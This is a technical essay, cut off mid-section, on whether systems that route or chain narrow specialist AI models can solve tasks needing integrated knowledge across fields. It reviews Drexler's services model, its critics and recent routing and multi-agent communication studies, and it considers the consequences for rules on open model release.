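# Cross-domain integration tasks as a limit on assemblies of narrow specialist models

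## Specialist models, routers and the claim about cross-domain tasks

A cross-domain integration task is a problem whose answer depends on how knowledge from two or more fields interacts. Suppose a factory wants to replace a solvent, and the law limits how much vapour may escape. The amount of vapour depends on the temperature of the process, and the chemist would choose a different temperature for each solvent. The limit depends on the plant's legal class, which depends on how the plant runs. Neither the chemist nor the lawyer can list the acceptable solvents without the other's reasoning. If the law instead listed the allowed solvents, the factory could pick one that also appeared on the chemist's list of solvents that dissolve the compound, and nobody would need to understand both subjects. Cross-domain integration tasks are the suspected weak point of AI systems that combine several narrow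 models.

A specialist model is trained or tuned to perform well in one domain and has little ability outside it. AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, is an extreme case. A general model, such as the language model behind a chat assistant, is trained on many domains and can be used across them.

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the input through the model's layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The system adds that token to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes, and each pass can draw on everything written so far. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which lets them produce a fact in an early pass and use it in a later one.

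### Three ways to combine specialists

*When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods of combining large language models (LLMs) into four levels, based on how much access they need to the models' internals. The four levels come down to three choices: pick one model, chain models through text, or join their internals.

A router decides which model handles a question. Developers typically train it on examples of which model gave the better answer to each question. In a variant called a cascade, a small model answers first, and the question goes to a larger model only if a scoring rule rates that answer too low. Routing takes little computation and works with models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. But only one model writes the final answer, so it leaves out anything the other specialists could have contributed.

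A pipeline is a chain of model calls in which later calls work from the text of earlier ones. One model may draft and another criticise, or a coordinator may hand out parts of a problem and collect the results. Each model receives only the text the previous one wrote, with no access to its internal computation. Feng and colleagues find that much of the research effort goes into this kind of text exchange, probably because redirecting text is easy to engineer and works with closed models. They identify the main hazard as errors in one model's output propagating to the next.

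A system can combine the internals of specialist models at the last layer or at earlier layers. A forward pass ends with a score for every possible next token, and the system can add two models' scores before choosing one. Adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, which favours tokens that are reasonably probable under both models. If a chemistry model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and a law model gives it 0.01, the product is 0.005. A token with a probability of 0.1 under both models has a product of 0.01 and ranks higher, even when the chemistry model's high probability for the first token was justified.

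Specialists can be joined more deeply by training layers or adapters (small sets of added weights that tune a base model) separately on different domains and then together, or by merging the weights of finished models. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) notes that merging requires models of the same architecture, and that mixing them layer by layer generally requires similar architectures. Unrelated specialists from different developers can therefore often be combined only by routing or by passing text between them.

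### What the claim says

An assembly is a system that combines several specialist models by any method. The claim is that an assembly may match a general model on every single-domain question and still fail on integration tasks, because no part of it has both bodies of knowledge when a task requires using them together. In its strong form, the claim is also that better specialists would not help, because even with stronger chemistry and law models, some part of the system would still have to combine their knowledge.

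The claim often includes the qualifier that the fields must interact "in one inference". The claim's strength depends heavily on what that phrase means.

If the claim is about a single forward pass, it is close to true by construction for routers and pipelines, since only one specialist's layers run in each pass and the other's knowledge can enter only as text already in the context. Joining the specialists' internals is the only method that could avoid this limit. This reading matters little, though, because a general model may also fail to combine two facts in a single pass when neither is written in its context, and hardly any serious question has to be answered without writing out intermediate steps.

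It can mean one model's written reasoning from the question to the final answer, with the same weights used throughout. A general model can write down the vapour figure, infer that it moves the plant into another legal class, and go back to lower the temperature. A chemistry specialist can write at any length and never reach the legal point. On this reading, the number of facts the specialist lacks matters less than whether its training enables it to detect that the problem has moved beyond chemistry.

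It can also mean one system's whole run, including every model call, message and tool use between the question and the delivered answer. Here specialists can exchange questions for as many rounds as the budget allows. The claim is then a prediction that text will not carry enough information between them, or that no component will produce the right question. This reading matters to users and regulators because they see only the final output, but it also makes the claim hardest to establish. A router that switches specialists at every token falls between the last two readings, because several sets of weights produce one continuous text of reasoning.

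### Why it matters for releasing models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards with further training or carefully worded prompts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that improvements made after release can raise a system's capabilities well beyond those found in its safety evaluations. Both papers would make a model's openness depend on an assessment of its own risks.

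A simpler rule would release narrow models openly and keep general ones closed. A model that only folds proteins or only reads contracts looks like a tool, and a regulator could tell it from a general assistant without measuring every dangerous skill. Published proposals more often contain parts of this rule than all of it. *Article IV*, a draft treaty article on AI training, permits training runs below 10^22 operations without approval and lets an international body grant exceptions by vote for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, would keep developing narrow and controllable systems but stop short of AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. He would also restrict what developers may release to the public. He notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the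 computation used for GPT-4, so narrow systems can be superhuman at their task and still fall far below any plausible limit on computation.

If people can assemble open specialists into a general assistant, a rule that restricts open release based on a model's breadth fails. Each specialist would comply with the rule, but together they would form the kind of system it was meant to keep closed. A cap on computation per training run has the same gap, because it does not by itself limit what several permitted models can do together. If assemblies fail at integration tasks, the breadth rule is more effective, at least against uses that depend on those tasks.

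Aguirre proposes composite systems in which no component comes close to general intelligence and only the whole is "both highly general and highly capable", with humans able to monitor how the parts interact. His programme therefore needs assembly to work, though the same technical fact would defeat the open-narrow rule. The two cases differ in who controls the assembly.

### The dispute since 2019

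Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is a book-length defence of the model that Aguirre cites. Drexler wanted to replace the picture of advanced AI as a single agent pursuing goals. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is an expanding collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks. Some of them coordinate others, and some develop new services when needed. Drexler argued that the collection as a whole could learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of skills, and that this is what "general intelligence" means.

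Much of his case rests on how human knowledge is organised. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering in parallel, and this works because "many blocks of specialized knowledge have little mutual dependence". A chemical plant does need a manager who works across these fields, but that manager's knowledge only partly overlaps with the specialists'. On this view, the solvent problem is real but uncommon, and a coordinator can handle it.

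Drexler also described a way to match tasks to services. A system represents each task and each service as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together, and it gives each task to the nearest service. He pictured services as tiles covering a space of tasks, with slower, more resource-intensive services building a new tile wherever a gap remains. The search is fast, and an algorithm he cites finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. This is routing on a large scale, and it has the same difficulty. The solvent problem lies near both chemistry and law, and sending it to a service for one field leaves out the other. Building a new service for it produces a model that covers both fields. Delegating the parts works only if the problem can be divided, however good the matching is.

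He cited a 2017 translation system as evidence from machine learning. In that system, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of its thousands of small networks, which came to specialise without anyone assigning them topics. The developers trained all the networks together, so the system shows division of labour inside one model but does not show that separately trained models can cooperate.

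Another problem with citing Drexler for the power of narrow models is that he limits the task, while the knowledge behind it may be very wide. His favourite example is a translation service that could draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering but would only translate. By the definition used here, that is a general model with a restricted job. His thesis can therefore hold even if assemblies of true specialists fail.

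Robin Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, collected the early objections. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure that it is safe by itself, but the less powerful each one is, "the harder it is to combine them" into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also argued that many complex tasks are hard to split into separate subtasks, and that getting modules to perform well together on new tasks seems to require a broad understanding of the world. He expected that services which need similar faculties would be more efficient as one system. The need for broad understanding is the strongest of these objections to assemblies, because if the coordinator must understand every field well enough to see how they interact, it is itself a general model.

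Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed with Drexler that structured collections of services would come first because they need less computation. But he expected a single system to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it, just as end-to-end training had already overtaken hand-structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

Hanson, an economist, sided largely with Drexler and recast the disagreement as one about "lumpiness". A lumpy service covers a wide set of tasks that would be much less efficient if split among several providers. Whether AI services will be lumpy resembles the old question of what firms should make themselves and what they should buy. Firms tend to do better making something in-house when the work needs tight coordination with their core choices, or when a useful arm's-length contract is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend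 to be more efficient. Hanson observed that people have long overestimated how large unregulated firms would grow, and that beginners similarly overestimate how easily they can build large software without internal structure. He thought Drexler's critics were making the same mistake.

Even someone who rejects his conclusion can use his analogy to work out where to look for lumps. A text interface is like an arm's-length contract because one model has to specify in words what it wants from another. That contract is hardest to write for integration tasks, where what to ask depends on an answer that has not come back yet. The history of firms cannot establish how common such tasks are.

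Matthew Barnett objected more than four years after the report, when chatbots were in wide use. He still accepted many parts of Drexler's model, perhaps even its core, but thought it had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. Training a separate model from scratch for every task makes sense while budgets are tiny, but becomes very wasteful when adequate performance is expensive. In Barnett's hypothetical example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation of it $1 billion. Both approaches cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks, separate models cost $10 trillion and the adapted general model about $1.01 trillion. Progress would then arrive in one large lump, contrary to Hanson's prediction. Barnett still expected specialised systems, but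 for a different reason. General models cost more to run, so he expected firms to compress them for jobs, such as translation, that do not need their full range of abilities.

Barnett's argument is about cost, and it leaves open whether an assembly of narrow models could do the work. It does change what "specialist" usually refers to, because a legal or medical model today is normally a general model with some extra training, and it may keep much of its ability in other fields. Releasing such a model openly comes close to releasing a general one, and an assembly of such models gives little evidence of what narrow ones could do. Drexler, looking back at about the same time, granted that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services and that language models had shown one general technology could provide many services. He maintained that the abstract model of services fitted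 events quite well, since firms were adapting language models to focused roles.

Most large teams of AI agents, which may look like his prediction come true, consist of copies of one general model, or a few general models, working under different instructions. Every member has had the same broad training, so it can follow a message about any subject and can often repair a vague request or notice a mistake from another field. Strictly specialist models lack that breadth of training. The success of these teams is good evidence for dividing labour among generalists, but it does not show that narrow models would suffice in their place.

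The same caution applies to Feng and colleagues' case for combining models. They argue that no single model is best at everything, citing November 2024 leaderboards on which Gemini, GPT-4o and a tuned version of InternLM each came first on a different test. All three are general models with somewhat different strengths.

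## Which tasks can be split between specialists and which cannot

Drexler held that most blocks of specialised knowledge depend little on one another, while Ngo held that many complex tasks are hard to divide. They may have had different tasks in mind. Whether specialists can split a task depends on how the answer in one domain affects the answer in another, and there are three degrees of this dependence.

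### Separable, one-way and mutual tasks

A task is separable if each specialist can find its part of the answer alone and a simple rule then combines the parts. The easy version of the solvent problem is separable because the factory only has to compare two lists. Dependence is one-way if one domain needs another's answer but not the reverse. If the process temperature and the plant's legal class were fixed, the chemist could work out the vapour from each solvent and the lawyer could then check the figures against the limit. Dependence is mutual if the best choice in each domain depends on the choice in the other. This is true of the original solvent problem, because the chemist may have to go back and choose another temperature to meet the legal limit.

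Organisation theory has had a similar scale since 1967, when James Thompson distinguished pooled, serial and reciprocal dependence between the units of a firm. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, object that his scale ranks the types of dependence but does not measure them, so it cannot show whether three pooled dependencies outweigh one reciprocal one. They also distinguish between being affected by another unit's decision and needing to know it, which matters for assemblies. A sales manager paid by volume does better whenever the credit manager approves an order, but the approval does not change what the sales manager should do. If the credit manager gains only when the two decisions match, the credit manager's better decision depends on what the sales manager chose, so only the credit manager has to know the other's decision before choosing.

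Engineers find the same degrees of dependence between tasks when they plan large designs. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) puts every task in a grid, marks which tasks need information from which others, and reorders the grid so that each task comes after the ones it needs. The reordering rarely succeeds completely. In the paper's twelve-task example, it leaves two groups of coupled tasks, one of four and one of three, while the other five tasks run in series or in parallel. Within a coupled group, either someone guesses a missing value, works through the tasks and then corrects the guess, or the teams negotiate. A guess works well if the missing value stays within predictable limits, so a dependence that looks strong on paper can be weak in practice.

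A big job is therefore usually a mixture of task types, and only its groups of coupled tasks are a serious problem for an assembly. These groups are hard to find because, as Eppinger and colleagues remark, interactions between subsystems are "often poorly understood and are rarely known in advance". Aircraft wings show what happens when a mutual dependence is treated as one-way. Optimising the aerodynamics first and the structure second gives a worse wing than optimising both together, because the first step ignores the structural weight that a different spread of lift would save.

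Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, looked for this pattern in language-model agents. They draw an agent's work as a graph, with a link from each step to the earlier steps it relies on. A bridge edge is a link whose removal cuts the graph in two, so only one result has to cross it, and they argue that this is where it is worth handing work to another agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent solved 76.7% of a set of command-line tasks, while three general methods for dividing work among agents solved between 67.5% and 71.5%. All three also did worse than the single agent at writing a whole code repository. On a test of everyday assignments, two of the three beat the single agent, the better one by 65.9 points to 53.6. Results with GPT-5.6 Luna were similar.

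These tests differ in many ways besides coupling, so comparing them is weak evidence on its own. Yuan and colleagues also built a method that creates a new agent only at a predicted bridge edge. It stayed within about two points of the single agent on the two coding tests and scored highest on the other two, which suggests that where a task is split matters more than how many agents work on it. However, all the agents in every run were copies of one general model.

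### Two specialists and one choice

Two specialist models can produce a bad joint answer even when neither makes a mistake, as a small constructed example shows. A chemist model and an engineer model must agree on one of three ways to run a process, and each can work out the drawbacks of every option in its own field.

| Option | Chemist's cost | Engineer's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
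| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The chemist recommends option 1 and the engineer recommends option 3. Each of these costs 9, while option 2 costs 4, but a coordinator that receives only the two recommendations has no reason to consider option 2. More capable specialists would make the same recommendations. The strong form of the claim is correct for a pipeline that passes on only recommendations.

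Asking each specialist for more than a single recommendation does not automatically fix this. Suppose each specialist ranks the options, and both put option 2 second. The rankings would stay the same if the chemist's costs were 0, 8 and 9 and the engineer's were 9, 8 and 0, but option 2 would then have the highest total cost of the three, 16. No rule that uses only the rankings can choose correctly in both cases. Reporting the costs, here six numbers, would be enough to settle the choice.

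The full table stops being practical when the options are combinations of many choices. In the worst case, where n yes-or-no choices all interact, it has 2^n rows, which is 1,024 for ten choices and more than a billion for thirty. If each choice had its own cost regardless of the others, thirty choices would need only thirty rows. If the choices interacted only in pairs, the 435 pairs would have four combinations each, or 1,740 numbers in total. Many rules are also much shorter than the table they generate. A lawyer, for example, can state an emission limit in one sentence without listing every plant that would break it. So the exponential table is the most a specialist might have to send, and most real problems probably need far less.

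A coordinator can also do without the table by asking specialists about particular options. A question such as "How bad would option 2 be for your part of the task?" is short and has a short answer, but the coordinator must be able to tell which of a billion options are worth asking about.

### Correct reports that carry no information

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, November 2026) measures how much information a given form of report loses. In its simplest case, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the firm delivered. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. If each agent reports the probability that the connectors match, each correctly reports 50%, whatever it has seen. The two reports therefore give no information about whether the connectors match, whereas exchanging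 the connector types would answer the question.

The reporting loss is defined as I(Y; U | S, P\*), where I is conditional mutual information. Y is the outcome to predict, here whether the connectors match. U is all the private evidence taken together, here the two types. S is whatever the agents share from the start. P\* is the list of probabilities they would report if each reasoned perfectly from S and its own evidence. The loss measures how much uncertainty about Y the evidence U would still remove for someone who already has S and P\*. It is zero when U would not improve a prediction of Y made from S and P\*. In the connector case, the reader (the model that receives the messages and gives the final answer) starts with one bit of uncertainty about Y. Both reports leave that uncertainty unchanged, but knowing the types would remove it. The loss is therefore one bit, the largest possible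 for a yes-or-no question.

P\* assumes that each agent reasons perfectly, so the loss comes from the form of the report, and a better sender cannot reduce it. A better reader cannot reduce it either because, by the data processing inequality, no processing can restore information the message left out.

The loss is zero when the agents have independent evidence about the same fact. Suppose three sensors are each right 70% of the time, a fault was as likely as not beforehand, and all three readings indicate a fault. Each agent sees one reading and reports 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 343 to 27, a probability of about 93%, which is what someone with all three readings would conclude. (If the agents also share some evidence, the formula has to count it only once.) In Chu and Shen's version of this task, pooled reports from two sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5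 recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. Pooling expert opinions works for questions like this but fails when facts matter mainly in combination, as they do by definition in integration tasks.

Chu and Shen's main test of this point extends the connector case. An order and a product each have a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating, with two possible values for each, which gives 64 combinations. They used four for development and tested on the other 60. Pooling probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of the 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a reader gave it in all 60. The two Qwen models and Google's small Gemma 4 model produced identical scores. Only 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible under the task's rules, so always answering "incompatible" without any reports would be right 72% of the time, almost as often as pooling (73%).

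They also varied the loss gradually. Each of two agents received a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code. Whether the bits agreed was a further clue that neither bit gave alone. Across nine settings, the pooling penalty they measured with the larger Qwen model was within 0.020 nats of the calculated loss (a bit is about 0.69 nats). The smaller model's penalty differed from the calculated loss by much more, because the model made mistakes both in estimating probabilities and in reading the complete evidence. The formula gives the limit set by the report, but a weak model's errors can hide that limit.

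### Asking before answering

Chu and Shen's other central case is a lookup. One agent holds a manual with K yes-or-no entries, and another knows which error code has come up. If the agent with the manual must speak first, without knowing the code, its message must let the other agent look up any of the K entries. There are 2^K ways to fill in the manual, and each needs a different message, which takes K bits. A result from communication complexity, the study of how much separated parties must exchange to compute something together, shows that the message still needs on the order of K bits even if occasional errors are allowed. If the agent with the code speaks first, it needs about log₂ K bits to name the entry, and the reply takes one more. For 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits instead of roughly a thousand.

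*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that the game of Twenty Questions works on the same principle. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one object among about a million because each question builds on the answers before it. The paper applies this to language models by having a small model ask a large one yes-or-no questions.

In Chu and Shen's experiment, both Qwen models worked through 100 manuals, half with 16 entries and half with 64, and the agents could deliver only 64 tokens per case. When the manual's holder had to send entries without knowing which one was requested, a fixed program sent seven, as many as would fit. These included the requested entry in only 29 cases, and with some guessing the reader reached 74 correct answers. When the holder of the code sent its message first, the reader got all 100 right. As a check, Chu and Shen repeated the task with the code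 visible to everyone from the start, and both methods scored 100.

A more compact notation removed the advantage of asking first. The original messages labelled every entry, so a complete 64-entry manual took 460 tokens. When the entries were written in an agreed order, with one hexadecimal digit for every four, the manual and the code together took at most 33 tokens. With this notation, agents that sent everything without asking answered all 50 sampled cases, as did agents that asked first. The bound is measured in bits, and at these sizes the agents had reached their token limit long before they reached the bound. An apparent limit on cooperation can therefore result from wasteful wording, at least when both sides know the agreed order.

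With 1,024 entries, the whole manual still fitted into a larger allowance of 256 tokens, but the reader got only 22 of 25 cases right. Raising the limit on written reasoning to eight times its original size brought the score to 25. Asking first also scored 25 and delivered only 28 tokens, but its three model calls used about eight times as much computation as a single call with the full manual under the original reasoning limit. Asking first also doesn't help if the code-holder sends no request. Gemma's code-holder left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, nearly always by sending an empty message, and asking first then gave 35 correct answers, slightly fewer than the 37 from sending entries blind. The reader was right in all 16 cases where both the code and the entry arrived.

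A message can contain everything the receiver needs and still not help it. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, prove that there are tasks where a receiver makes no errors with the raw material but is wrong almost half the time with a shorter message that preserves all the relevant information. The proof shows only that such tasks exist, but their experiments suggest that the problem is not rare. A large Qwen model sent short messages to a smaller one that had to choose the next action. The messages raised the receiver's accuracy from 63% to 78% on a test of finding the right place in a body of code, but lowered it from 89% to 65% on a test of using software tools. Sending the full context instead could also do harm, and on the code test it cut the receiver's accuracy to 29%.

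What a specialist should report also depends on what the reader can check afterwards. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies two providers who must offer the same appointment slot. Each specialist knows the one slot its provider has free, and a coordinator receives a short report from each and can then check individual slots. Suppose there are a hundred slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each specialist may send one digit. If both send the first digit and the digits agree, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks. If one sends the first digit and the other sends the second, only one slot remains possible, and two checks are enough. In both cases, the reports are accurate, equally long and equally informative about their own providers. The number of checks differs only because of how the two reports combine,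 which neither specialist could see from its own record.

Ao and colleagues also compared reviewing the specialists' reports again with consulting the original records. In eight scheduling cases, a language model planned from the reports and got five right. A second model that reviewed the plans using the same reports also got five right. A reviewer that could open the original records got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 more records per case. Eight cases are very few, but the researchers also calculated that the first plans were already the best possible given the reports, so further review of the same text could not improve them.

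### Why counting domains misleads

On this account, an assembly's limit depends less on the number of domains than on what its messages carry and whether its members can ask each other questions. If an answer only has to be acceptable in every domain, ten specialists can solve a ten-domain problem by each sending a list of acceptable options. But two specialists can fail if each sends a recommendation when the other needs to know how much worse the alternatives would be.

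In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) come close to testing which tasks can be split. They divided the data for 30 programming problems among 2 to 100 copies of the same model. In the easiest group, such as finding the largest number, each copy could summarise its own share and one copy could combine the summaries. In the middle group, such as running totals, copies needed results mainly from their neighbours. In the hardest group, such as sorting, any copy's output could depend on any other copy's data. They also gave the whole input to a single copy, to separate the effect of dividing the work on performance from the difficulty of the problem.

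With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, dividing the data between just two agents lowered the success rate relative to a single copy by 15% in the easiest group, 31% in the middle group and 49% in the hardest, where the data were heavily entangled. In the easiest group, where the data were separable, it took a hundred agents to produce a similar loss, 50%. Within each group, losses generally grew with team size, and in the hardest group teams of 50 or more never succeeded. Some of the losses came from poor execution, which a theory of message content would not predict. Agents often submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others, and some made arithmetic mistakes after receiving all the data.

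All of these agents held their facts in their prompts. Each fact, such as a connector type or a row of a manual, was a discrete item, and in Chu and Shen's experiments a program copied each selected fact into the message unchanged. A specialist model's expertise is in its weights, and the model cannot list all of it. "Forward all the facts" therefore has no direct equivalent for a chemistry model, which can only answer about the cases it is asked about and may answer wrongly. But it can also answer about a solvent that appears in no table. For both reasons, being able to ask follow-up questions should matter more to an assembly of real specialists than it did to these agents.

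Formulating a question is also harder for specialists. In the lookup task, the agent with the error code knew that the manual existed and that it should send the code. A law model that has never learned that vapour depends on temperature has no basis for requesting the temperature. The bound of log₂ K bits plus one covers sending a question that has already been formulated, but not the knowledge needed to formulate it.

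## Sending each question to one specialist

Routing avoids the problem of what specialists should tell each other, because only one of them works on any given question. The router reads the question, scores every specialist on how likely it is to answer correctly, and passes the question to the one with the highest score. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write this rule as an argmax, which picks the option with the largest value:

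r(q) = argmaxₘ p̂(q, m)

Here q is the question, m ranges over the models, and p̂(q, m) is the router's estimate of the probability that model m answers q correctly.

### What a perfect router can solve

A router that sends each question to one specialist can do no better on that question than the best specialist. An imaginary perfect router, usually called an oracle, would pick a specialist that answers correctly whenever there is one. Even this router would fail on every question that no specialist can solve alone.

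A constructed example with three specialists and one mixed question shows what this means for integration tasks.

| Question | Chemistry model | Law model | Engineering model | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which solvents dissolve the compound? | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Which legal class covers this plant? | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| How much heat can the vessel remove? | wrong | wrong | right | right |
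| Which solvent and temperature keep the plant within its vapour limit? | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

A router that chose at random would get one question in four right on average. Perfect routing raises that to three in four at most, because every specialist gets the last question wrong. A system could split that question by subject among several models, but it would then need a way to combine their replies and would no longer be a pure router.

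Real sets of models similarly leave some questions that no model in the set solves. *Brick* (Massa and Cristofanilli, 2026) tested three general models on 5,504 questions. The best model solved 75.02%, and an oracle choosing among the three for each question would have solved 83.25%. None of the three solved the remaining 16.75%. The Brick router solved 76.98%, closing about a quarter of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Cascades have the same limit, since the answer they finally accept also comes from one model. The two published cascades in the comparison scored 69.42% and 73.40%, less than always using the best model.

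Models answer with some randomness, so measured oracles tend to overstate the limit. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a question and a benchmark records one attempt from each, at least one will be right 75% of the time, but a router that must choose one model can't do better than 50%. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) measured this effect by sampling each model 30 times per problem. Picking the model with the best success rate on each problem gave 97.40%, while oracles based on a single sample ranged from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which sample the researchers kept.

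The bound applies to a given set of models, and it does not show that those models cannot solve integration tasks. If a chemistry specialist has kept enough knowledge of law from its general training to solve the vapour question, a good router can send the question to that specialist.

### Routing by domain label

The simplest router sorts questions by subject. In *MoDEM*, Simonds, Kurniawan and Lau (2024) trained a small text classifier to label each question as maths, health, science, coding or other, and sent the question to the model they had chosen for that label. The classifier was right on 97% of test questions from the datasets it was trained on, and on 81% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was not in its training data. In one mistake, it labelled a question about burial without a casket as "other", while the researchers had labelled it as health.

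The larger version of MoDEM scored 87.7% on MMLU, against 86.0% for the general model Llama 3.1 70B. This comparison is a weak test of specialists, because three of the five "experts" were general models. One of these, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 86.1% alone. The gain was much larger in mathematics, where MoDEM used a specialist and scored 85.9% on the MATH benchmark, against Llama's 65.7%. Simonds and colleagues left for future work the questions that need several experts.

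Even within one subject, a label may not identify the right model. Massa and Cristofanilli point out that a request for a simple calculator and a hard problem about the Riemann zeta function can both count as maths or as code, yet they need very different models. Averages from *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which compares routing methods on 33 models and 21 datasets, suggest how far routing by label falls short. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports these averages as 68.01 for the best single model and 91.64 for the oracle. Sending each question to the model that did best on its dataset scored only 73.10, achieving about a fifth of the possible gain.

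Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, found the opposite. He gave 294 questions to 14 general models twice and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right both times. By that rule, the best single model failed 29 questions that another model could answer. A fixed table that assigned one model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of them. Lee's stricter rule removes many lucky answers, but luck probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, since Lu and colleagues found that about 93% of the oracle's lead on one of their benchmarks remained when they took a majority over ten samples. Lee's task types also differ more than school subjects do, because they include calling software tools, extracting data from documents and declining to use a tool. He fitted and scored the table on the same questions, so it would probably recover a smaller share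 on new questions.

### Estimating competence with a scout

A router can instead estimate how each model will do on the particular question. Bharucha and Pandhare (2026), in *ScoutRoute*, do this with a scout, a small language model that reads the question but does not answer it. The candidates were three general models and two specialists, one for maths and one for code. The procedure has five steps:

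1. The scout runs one forward pass over the question. ScoutRoute keeps its hidden state, the list of numbers that the scout's layers compute from the text, and a measure of how confident the scout is.
2. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, shortens the hidden state to a smaller list, e.
3. For each candidate i, a small classifier called a probe computes Pᵢ = σ(wᵢ · e + bᵢ). The weights wᵢ and bᵢ come from training questions that record whether that candidate was right, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.
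4. A separate classifier uses the question's wording to guess which of four benchmarks it belongs to. For maths and coding questions, the matching specialist keeps the question unless another candidate's probability is higher by more than a set threshold, δ. For the two broader benchmarks, ScoutRoute uses the scout's confidence instead of the probes.
5. The candidate with the highest score answers, and no other candidate runs.

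For the broader benchmarks, the formula in step 4 as written gives every candidate the same scout confidence, so an argmax over that confidence cannot choose between them.

ScoutRoute chose a model that answered correctly on 67.80% of the test questions, compared with about 35% for random choice and 82.66% for the oracle. Bharucha and Pandhare do not compare it with always using the best of the five models, so the result does not show that routing was worthwhile. Coding questions were answered correctly 67.47% of the time when the router kept them with the coding specialist, but only 15.62% of the time when it moved them to another model. The router may have moved questions it should have left with the specialist, or it may have moved mostly questions that none of the models could solve.

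The specialists were worse scouts than a small general model. Bharucha and Pandhare measured how well the probes separated questions a candidate would get right from those it would get wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that read the general model scored 0.90, while those that read the maths and coding specialists scored 0.72 and 0.68. Judging which model can answer a question seems to take some breadth, which fits Ngo's argument that a coordinator needs broad understanding. But the choice of scout had little effect on final accuracy, which was between 65% and 69% for all of them.

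More elaborate routers have not come much closer to the oracle. Lu and colleagues tested 21 methods on five benchmarks, and the best was still 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below it. The top five methods were within 0.22 points of each other on average, and a simple method that finds similar training questions and copies what worked for them did as well as any. On one benchmark, the questions that at most three of nine models could answer made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the shortfall. The routers had mostly learned which models were good on average. Ten times as much training data, larger encoders and further tuning together added only 1.24 points.

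Routers therefore do worst on questions that few models can solve, and integration tasks would be among them if any specialist could solve them. If none can, every probe should return a low probability, but the router still picks the model with the highest one. A router could instead decline to answer when all the scores are low, which would make the assembly safer to use but no more capable.

### What happens when a question goes to the wrong specialist

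In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tuned 13 open models for customer-support work and tested the specialists on each other's tasks. They scored written answers by word overlap with a reference answer. The table shows results for one specialist, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, before and after it was tuned to write chatbot responses.

| Task | Qwen3-8B before tuning | Chatbot-response specialist |
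|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | 29.4 | 42.3 |
| Question answering | 49.0 | 18.1 |
| Dialogue summaries | 38.2 | 14.4 |

Tuning raised the specialist's score on its own task by 12.9 points and lowered its scores on the other two by 30.9 and 23.8 points. Some of this loss probably comes from the form of output the specialist was trained to produce. Specialists transferred better between tasks that called for similar output. Those trained on lists of action items and on meeting summaries scored 57.1 and 48.3 on each other's tasks, while one trained to output a single label for a call scored below 5 on every writing task. Laskar and colleagues also averaged each Qwen3-8B specialist's weights with those of the original model. On the public datasets, this raised scores on other tasks by an average of 6.9 points and lowered scores on the specialists' own tasks by 0.2 points, so at least some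 of the lost ability was recoverable.

A specialist can be worse at its own task than the model it came from. Qwen3-8B scored 49.0 on question answering before tuning and 39.6 after full tuning for that task, possibly because it had only 200 training examples, all simulated, while experts wrote the test set. A router that chose models by their labeled specialty would have sent these questions to the weaker model.

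The study shows that tuning can leave a model with quite narrow skills in practice, but all of these were office tasks in one line of business, so it provides little evidence about knowledge of separate fields. If a specialist does this much worse when a whole question is outside its task, it may also do badly on the half of an integration task that it was not trained for, but no result here measures that.

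### Why commercial routers are a poor test of narrow models

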